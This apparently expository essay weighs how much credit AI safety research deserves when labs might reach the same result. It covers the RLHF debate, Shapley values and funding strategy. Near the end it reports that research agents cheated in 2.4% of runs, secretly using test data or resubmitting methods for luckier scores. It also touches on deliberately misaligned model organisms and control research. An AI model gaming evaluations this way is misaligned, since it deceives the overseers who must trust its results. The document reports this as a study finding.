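The fullest public debate about the value of a head start concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began inside a lab and trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he saw it as a basic step toward harder ways of making AI systems do what people want. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. Some people concerned about AI safety argued that RLHF had made AI more useful and profitable, and so had brought dangerous systems closer.

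Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a LessWrong post published two months after ChatGPT's release, arguing that others would have developed RLHF anyway and that this was becoming more certain over time. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. In the five cases, the claim that others would have found a result reduces the credit due to its discoverers, but here it was part of Christiano's defense because it reduced the harm he could have caused.

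Habryka gave two reasons to doubt that labs would have developed RLHF anyway. A long time had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and no other lab focused on making AI more capable had built its own RLHF system in that time. He didn't count Anthropic, which had built one, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good, because Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. As evidence, he wanted to see RLHF teams at organizations that Christiano had not influenced.

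Habryka was right to ask for independent teams, but the lack of them is weaker evidence than he suggested. OpenAI had published its method in 2017, and other companies may have ignored it because they saw no commercial use for it yet. Christiano claimed that they would have adopted it once it mattered.

They also disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought OpenAI could have trained a similar chatbot on examples of good conversations instead. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved. Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that it gave developers much finer control, particularly over the controversial remarks that had damaged earlier chatbots.

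A few weeks later, Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which users had provoked into hostile behavior. An outsider had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took this as a sign that a company without RLHF could not make a viable product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since older models trained without RLHF repeated themselves less than Bing did. Neither could check, because Microsoft had not said how it trained the chatbot.

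### Being early on purpose

One critic in the discussion argued that if people would have built RLHF anyway, Christiano's work must have made no difference. Christiano replied that by the same reasoning, scaling up language models would have made no difference to when advanced AI arrives. He thought the main effect of any work in most of science and engineering was to make things happen sooner. If he is right, a result can be valuable even if someone else would have reached it later, since that is true of nearly every useful result.

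Habryka also recalled that people working on RLHF had earlier defended it by saying it might well not happen without them. He argued that they could not rely on that claim when counting the benefits and then say RLHF would have happened anyway when counting the harms.

Christiano said he never thought RLHF wouldn't happen. He said his team started before it was commercially important, and others would have done it later, when it was. This is consistent because the month-by-month calculation can give different lead times for different effects. In the early years, when no one else was doing the work, safety researchers could use RLHF to start on the next set of problems. The commercial effects came later, when other companies might have been ready to build it themselves.

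Those early years were worth less if safety researchers could not use them, which Christiano found the most compelling argument against his work's impact. Most of the follow-up methods he wanted to try, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge, did not work well on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected them to work on much smaller models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have worked on something else until others built RLHF. He also wrote that hastening a ChatGPT-style awakening by a week was not a major harm, partly because so little work was being done to reduce AI risk in a typical week of 2018.

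### One to four weeks or eight to sixteen

The two also tried to estimate how much sooner ChatGPT's release would bring about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Habryka first compared the release to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano objected that, by the same reasoning, GPT-3, Google's decisions and many other events would also have enormous effects, which would add up to far more than the investment they were supposed to explain. He suggested estimating instead "how many dollars of investment how far forward in time" the release had moved, which is the lead-time formula applied to money.

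Habryka and Christiano partly resolved their disagreement when Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment in 2023, which he guessed was $200–500 billion. His $10 billion was 2–5% of that, and Christiano was willing to accept it. But they still disagreed about how much sooner AGI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano estimated one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Habryka thought the extra money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment, which made each dollar perhaps three to five times as effective. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. After reading that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer product in history, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

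| Question | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Would others have built RLHF? | Yes, once it mattered commercially | Doubtful without the people Christiano influenced |
| What made ChatGPT succeed? | Its format, easy access and progress the public had missed | Mostly RLHF |
| How much sooner will AGI arrive because of the release? | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| What usually drives technology? | Underlying conditions | Particular events and chance |

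The last row describes what Christiano called a persistent difference between them, which applied to other technologies as well as AI. Someone who thinks underlying conditions drive technology will expect short lead times everywhere, so the two could look at the same dates and staff lists and still disagree.

These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, not RLHF. Christiano's wild guess was that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which by his figures implies a speedup of four to eight weeks or more.

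Christiano complained about effects that add up to more than the total, and another commenter replied that this is normal. If two founders of a company would each have failed without the other, removing either one removes the whole company, so each can claim credit for all of it. Shares that add up to the total require a different measure.

### Two ways to divide the credit

The lead-time formula estimates marginal credit, which is what would be lost if one contributor were removed and the others stayed. The Shapley value is a contributor's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined.

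Suppose a university's result is worth 100. If the university had not done the work, a lab would have published the same result later, when it would have been worth only 80. If both do the work, the total is still 100.

| Order of joining | University adds | Lab adds |
|---|---|---|
| University, then lab | 100 | 0 |
| Lab, then university | 20 | 80 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 60 | 40 |

The university's marginal credit is 20, which is the value of its head start. The lab's is zero, because the university would have produced the full 100 without it. The marginal credits add up to 20, whereas the Shapley values add up to the 100 that the world gained.

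The reverse happens when both contributors are necessary. If we assume for simplicity that discovering emergent misalignment required both Betley's team and OpenAI's fine-tuning service, each has a marginal credit of 100 and a Shapley value of 50.

Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues for assigning credit by Shapley value instead of marginal credit. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so removing either one would have changed little. Each therefore gets zero marginal credit, even though together they invented calculus. The Shapley value gives each of them half. Sempere notes that it is the only measure with all of these properties: the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, contributors who add nothing get nothing, and it doesn't matter who acted first.

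Sempere also argues that marginal credit can lead people to make bad decisions. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. Together they could fund a $2,000 project worth 15, or each could fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If they fund the large project, each can claim the full 15, because it would have failed if either gift had been missing. If each wants the most marginal credit, they will choose the large project, even though the two small ones are worth 20 together. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the large project and 10 each for the small ones, so maximizing Shapley value would lead them to the better choice.

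### What the Shapley value gets wrong

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that this works only while both people are still deciding. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 toward the large project, Alice can add 15 by completing it or 10 by funding her own. Under a simple use of the Shapley value, she would still choose the 10. Ord suggested treating others' past decisions as fixed and using the Shapley value only for those still open. When only one decision remains open, the two measures give the same answer.

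*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that large funders are rarely in this situation, because other funders watch what they do and adjust. Its main example is the three Western COVID-19 vaccines that regulators approved at about the same time. If three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that any given team is the only one to succeed is 12.5%, so its marginal credit is 12.5% of a vaccine's value. The three teams' credits add up to 37.5%, although the chance of getting at least one vaccine is 87.5%. If each team gave up because its own credit looked too small, there would be no vaccine.

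A commenter pointed out that the 12.5% figure holds only if the other two teams will definitely go ahead. If they might give up for the same reason, each team's expected marginal credit is higher. On this view, marginal credit is the right measure, and the mistake is in predicting what the other teams will do. The commenter also showed that using the Shapley value can lead to too much work. Suppose a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2.

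| Teams | Chance of at least one success | Expected benefit | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The third team adds a benefit of 1 at a cost of 2, so it should not start. But with three teams, each has a Shapley value of about 0.33 after costs, so all three would see a reason to go ahead. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, replied that a positive Shapley value only shows that the work is better than doing nothing, and that the teams should compare the work with their other options. The first commenter proposed that the teams talk to each other and agree on who should try. The post's author later accepted that the Shapley value was the wrong tool for choosing which projects to fund.

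The Shapley value also depends on whom one counts as a contributor. If a second lab could also have produced the result worth 80, the university's Shapley value falls from 60 to about 47, while its marginal credit stays at 20. Each lab receives about 27, even if neither ever worked on the problem. Sempere accepts this in an example where a government agency would have paid for malaria nets if a charity had not done so first. The agency spends nothing on the nets and still gets a quarter of the credit. This may reasonably describe who made the outcome secure, but most people would not call it credit for doing something.

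The Shapley value is still useful in the sparse autoencoder case. Suppose both the outside team and Anthropic's 2023 team needed Anthropic's earlier work on superposition, and either team could then have demonstrated the method alone. If we ignore the three weeks between their papers, the marginal credit of the earlier work is 100 and that of each team is zero. Under the Shapley value, the earlier work gets 67 and each team gets 17. The Shapley figures better describe how the method came about, though they depend on the assumption that nobody else would have thought of the problem.

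### Which measure suits which decision

Marginal credit is suited to deciding what to do next when other people's plans are settled or predictable. A researcher choosing between two projects, or a funder choosing between grants, should ask what each would add to what others will do anyway. Marginal credit also measures what the world would have lost without a particular paper.

The Shapley value is well suited to dividing something, such as a prize or the credit in a history of the field, among people who have already done the work. It also helps catch double counting. If a university's funder and a lab each report the full value of a joint result, their reports add up to twice its value.

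Sempere's argument about incentives applies most strongly to rewards that people know about in advance. A prize based only on marginal credit would give almost nothing to either sparse autoencoder team. Researchers who expected this would avoid any problem that another good team was working on, including problems important enough to need two teams.

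## Which research to fund when labs may get there first

A funder has to estimate lead time before the work is done, without dates or citations to go by. But it can look at what the labs already publish on a subject and ask what the labs would gain by doing more.

### What the companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers went through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with relevant words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They then put each paper into the single category that fitted best.

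| Area | Aim | Papers | Expected change in company effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models better on people's judgments | 31 | Little decline |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain what happens inside a model | 19 | Little decline |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Little decline |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities | 9 | Little decline |
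| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 | Some growth |
| Honest AI | Make models report what they believe | 3 | Some growth |
| Safety by design | Replace today's methods with intrinsically safer ones | 2 | Little growth |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge | 2 | Some growth |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build models that misbehave, to study them | 1 | Little growth |
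| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting | 0 | Little growth |
| Control | Limit the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | Growth if outsiders show promise |

Because companies keep some work private, the team also asked how research in each area would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Three areas had few papers and gave companies weak incentives to work on them. The first is building deceptive models to study them, which may alarm the public, give regulators a reason to act, and make it easier for a court to find the company negligent if a similar product later causes harm. The second is preventing bad interactions between different companies' systems. It may be unclear whom to blame for these, so neither company has much reason to prevent them. The third is safety by design, which would take years and require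 moving away from deep learning, the technique behind all the companies' products.

The counts are less reliable than the reasoning about incentives. The search missed DeepMind's work on Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between agents, partly because the title contained none of the search terms. A reader who knew DeepMind's interpretability research said the automated data missed about half of it.

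### Which gaps remain in 2026

The prediction about model organisms has held up worst. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a study in which they deliberately trained models that became misaligned. Delaney and colleagues had said Anthropic might continue such work because its researchers had pioneered it, but they gave no reason to expect it from OpenAI. One likely explanation is that OpenAI had less to lose once outsiders had shown the problem in its own model. A funder who followed the map in September 2024 might have funded work like Betley's, two months before his team discovered emergent misalignment. The gap later narrowed, but the grant would still have been excellent because the labs were responding to the outside result.

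The map's forecast for control is explicitly conditional in the same way, with companies expected to take up the idea if outsiders showed that it was promising. A funder can't treat a lab's future plans as fixed when they depend on the research the funder is considering.

The gap in multi-agent safety has partly closed. In 2026 Anthropic reported that teams of AI agents working toward a common goal found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. A company that runs such a team is clearly responsible for it. Blame is unclear when different companies' systems interact, and that narrower gap probably remains.

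The prediction about safety by design probably still holds, since the companies still build their products with deep learning. But an area that companies neglect may have other sponsors. The British government's research agency ARIA has committed £59 million to one branch, which seeks mathematical guarantees that a system's risk stays below a set level. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was long a leading supporter of a more theoretical branch, but moved away from it because it doubted the work would produce significant results in time. Delaney and colleagues warn that their map can't identify good grants by itself, because they didn't assess how promising each area was, whether research in it could do harm, or who was best placed to do it.

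The categories are also too broad for choosing individual projects. Robustness covers both attacks like GCG, which a lab would probably have found within months, and failures like the CoinRun agent's, which took longer to attract attention. A better guide is whether a lab has described the specific problem in print and whether the problem threatens something the lab sells. It also matters why a problem is unsolved. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes problems on which scientists disagree, problems where current practice conflicts with established risk management, and problems where everyone agrees on the answer but nobody has implemented it properly. Research grants are best suited to the first kind.

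### How much outsiders contribute

Some people think that funders underestimate how much safety work happens without their money. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, pointed out that academics who study robustness or transparency often produce useful safety research without calling it that. He estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and multiplied that number by the share of their work relevant to controlling very advanced AI:

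relevant share = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

Here *C* is the share of academic AI work that makes systems more capable, and *S* is the share that makes current systems safer. *CS* is the fraction of capability work that also helps with current safety, and *SL* is the fraction of current safety work that also helps with advanced AI. Leech then assumed that this work was 80% less effective than research aimed directly at the problem.

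If *C* is 80%, *S* is 5%, and both overlaps are 10% (illustrative values, not Leech's), the relevant share is 1.3%, or 1,170 of 90,000 academics. After the discount, they are worth 234 dedicated researchers. For comparison, an annual review of the field listed only about 110 AI researchers who had published in 2019. But if *SL* is 1%, the 234 falls to 23. Leech concluded that academics contributed at least on the same order as dedicated groups, but stressed that his estimates were rough.

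Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that dedicated groups had done roughly 70% of the work, weighted by value. He thought the hardest problems need people who are deliberately trying to solve them. He also noted that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, but considered two that dedicated groups made in a single recent year more significant. In the illustration above, if 110 dedicated researchers did 70% of the work by value, the academics did the equivalent of another 47 dedicated researchers' work, which implies a discount of 96% rather than 80%.

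Leech's dedicated groups included the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and he guessed that about a third of their work took place at universities, so his dispute with Shlegeris was not about labs and outsiders. The five cases offer some support to both men. K-FAC came from work on faster training, as Leech would expect, and the CoinRun experiment came from people studying AI risk, as Shlegeris would expect. Work by people studying AI risk is usually the better choice for a funder, because ordinary research grants would have paid for K-FAC anyway.

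### Whether outsiders need frontier models

Grants to outside researchers bring results forward by less time if important safety research requires models that only the labs have. Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety research has to involve frontier models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Critics answer that researchers can do most of the important work with theory or with older and open models.

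One 2026 attempt to answer this question used a language model to score 477 safety papers and posts, mostly from 2023 to 2025, by how much each central result depended on frontier models.

| Dependence on frontier models | All 477 | Most-cited quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None, or weaker models were enough | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Stronger models helped but were not necessary | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Frontier models were necessary | 2.7% | 7.3% |

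The differences between subfields were larger. All 43 theory papers and 86.5% of interpretability papers fell in the first row, while most work on evaluations fell in the second. The scores are approximate. The person who ran the analysis checked ten by hand, and five matched while five were off by one level. The sample also excludes the labs' unpublished work, which may be where frontier models matter most.

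A more serious problem is that the analysis asked whether a result *could* have been established on a weaker model, which is much easier to judge in hindsight. Researchers can now study emergent misalignment in very small models, but without GPT-4o, Betley's team would probably have missed it or found it later. The 2.7% figure is therefore probably too low for discoveries.

Open models are likely to be enough for most outside work on theory and interpretability. For evaluations and control, a grant may achieve little unless the funder also helps the team get access. Strauss and colleagues think access designed for outside researchers will probably require legal protection for them. Without it, they expect research on models already in public use to depend on partnerships with the companies.

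### Why fund work that labs would repeat

A lab that reaches a result might not publish it. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee described the company's review of papers as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. He said most of their comments were about how a paper would look, not whether it was sound, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. Regulators and other developers can't use results that a lab keeps private, but an outside team can publish its evidence and code.

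Independence matters most when research evaluates the lab itself. Delaney and colleagues counted nine company papers on safety evaluations and found that companies had strong incentives to write more, which would normally be a reason to spend money elsewhere. They still recommended funding outside evaluations, because a company benefits from tests that its own models can pass. Hiring an outside firm to write the tests solves only part of the problem, since companies may prefer firms that write easy ones. Governments and philanthropists don't have this conflict of interest.

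Outside groups are sometimes less independent than they look. Transformer reports that the founder and several researchers of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, came from the labs. It also reports that a small group of donors funds much of the field, and the largest, Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's own main funder. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability partly to Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". If he is right, some donors have been funding the work a lab was most likely to do anyway.

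Grants also pay to train people, who may later do work that nobody planned. Applications to MATS, the program through which Hoagy Cunningham entered the field, have grown about twentyfold in three years. Labs may soon train fewer beginners themselves. The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown told a July 2026 conference he would choose the company's newest model over a human research intern for most tasks, and that human internships at the company were likely to be scarce. This could make outside training more valuable, or labs could need fewer of the people it produces.

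### The case for funding only what labs neglect

These benefits cost money that could go to research no lab will do. Delaney and Guest, in *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, conclude that governments and philanthropists should fund that neglected work. Delaney and colleagues add that supporting approaches that differ from the companies' also makes it less likely that the whole effort fails at once.

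The lead-time formula can test this argument if we multiply it by the chance that a project succeeds. The numbers below are invented.

| Project | Chance of success | Lead time | Benefit per month | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular topic | 60% | 4 months | 10 | 24 |
| Neglected topic | 15% | 36 months | 10 | 54 |
| Neglected topic with less useful results | 15% | 36 months | 4 | 22 |
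| Popular topic that a lab might keep private | 60% | 11.2 months | 10 | 67 |

The neglected topic is worth more than twice as much as the popular one, even though it will probably fail. It loses that advantage if its results are less useful, and lower usefulness may be one reason the labs neglect it. In the last row, there is a 30% chance that a lab would keep the result private for two more years. That adds 7.2 months to everyone else's expected wait, which is enough to make the popular topic the best choice.

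Funding only what labs neglect therefore makes sense for topics where labs publish promptly and have no reason to slant the results, such as most interpretability research. It makes less sense for evaluations and for problems that would embarrass a company.

This comparison doesn't apply to some valuable work, because nobody could have proposed the research in advance. No funder could have chosen emergent misalignment as a topic in 2024, for example. A funder could have backed a group that likes to train models on strange data and see what happens, but that choice would have depended more on judging the people than on predicting what labs would do.

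### Automated research inside the labs

Labs now use their own models for some of their research, which could shorten the delays these estimates depend on. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the company's figures show how much work it gives to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace.

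Anthropic's evidence is more detailed and concerns safety directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and shared the results. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

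The team compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who covered seven of the ten problems and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Anthropic reported that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their advantage is luck.

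The cost difference is harder to dismiss. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for two days cost at most $960, not counting the computers that trained the models, while a single human idea cost up to $1,200.

An independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), had much worse results. Agents were given the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. They did all the engineering without help, but the original authors, grading the agents' papers as reviewers would, scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than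 half their credits unspent.

The test covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But a second run of one question, with a different company's model, failed in nearly all the same ways. The two studies' results most likely differed because Anthropic's agents had a score to improve, while the others had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

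### What faster labs do to credit

Automation should therefore shorten the wait most for results, such as GCG, that researchers can reach by improving a measurable score. If agents cut the lab's expected wait on the popular topic from four months to one, the value of an outside team's head start falls from 24 to 6. If the lab might keep the result private, the same change reduces the value only from 67 to 49, because agents can speed up the discovery without making the lab publish sooner.

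Credit for noticing something unexpected should fall less. Agents could already run the CoinRun experiment, but someone has to think of moving the coin. If agents learn to choose good questions, this advantage will shrink too. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models.

Researchers outside the labs can use agents too. Chen and colleagues released their code, and Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, released a similar agent that had reduced safety failures with little human help. Labs will still have their strongest models first, but a small university group may now be able to try a hundred variations of a method. The need to try that many used to be a reason to leave such work to a lab.

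Faster research also creates more results to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents detect, because many of the tasks are hard to supervise. Chen and colleagues chose problems with public tests partly to avoid this. They still found cheating, such as secretly using test data or resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score, in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. They relied on another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 to approve the agents' code, so the true rate may be higher.

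Funders could pay outside researchers to build the tests that AI agents try to pass and to reproduce the labs' most important automated results. A lab could do both itself, but it would be checking its own work with its own models.
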